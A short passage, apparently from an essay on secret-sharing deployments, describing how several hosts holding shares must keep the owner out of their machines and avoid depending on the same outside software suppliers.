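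None of this works if the owner's administrators can log in to the hosts and replace the program by hand. The hosts have to run the cloud accounts themselves, as Amazon does on Bedrock, and their own engineers have to handle faults. They can send the owner error messages but should withhold crash files and full message records, which may contain parts of shares. Problems then take somewhat longer to fix, and the owner has to trust each host's engineers to do the work properly.

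Even hosts that keep the owner out may depend on the same outside suppliers. Three hosts could each review every line of the owner's program and still run the same security scanner on the machines that hold their shares. To prevent an attack like the one on Trivy from reaching all three, they would have to list the software that can read those machines' memory or install programs on them, and make sure that no item is on all three lists.
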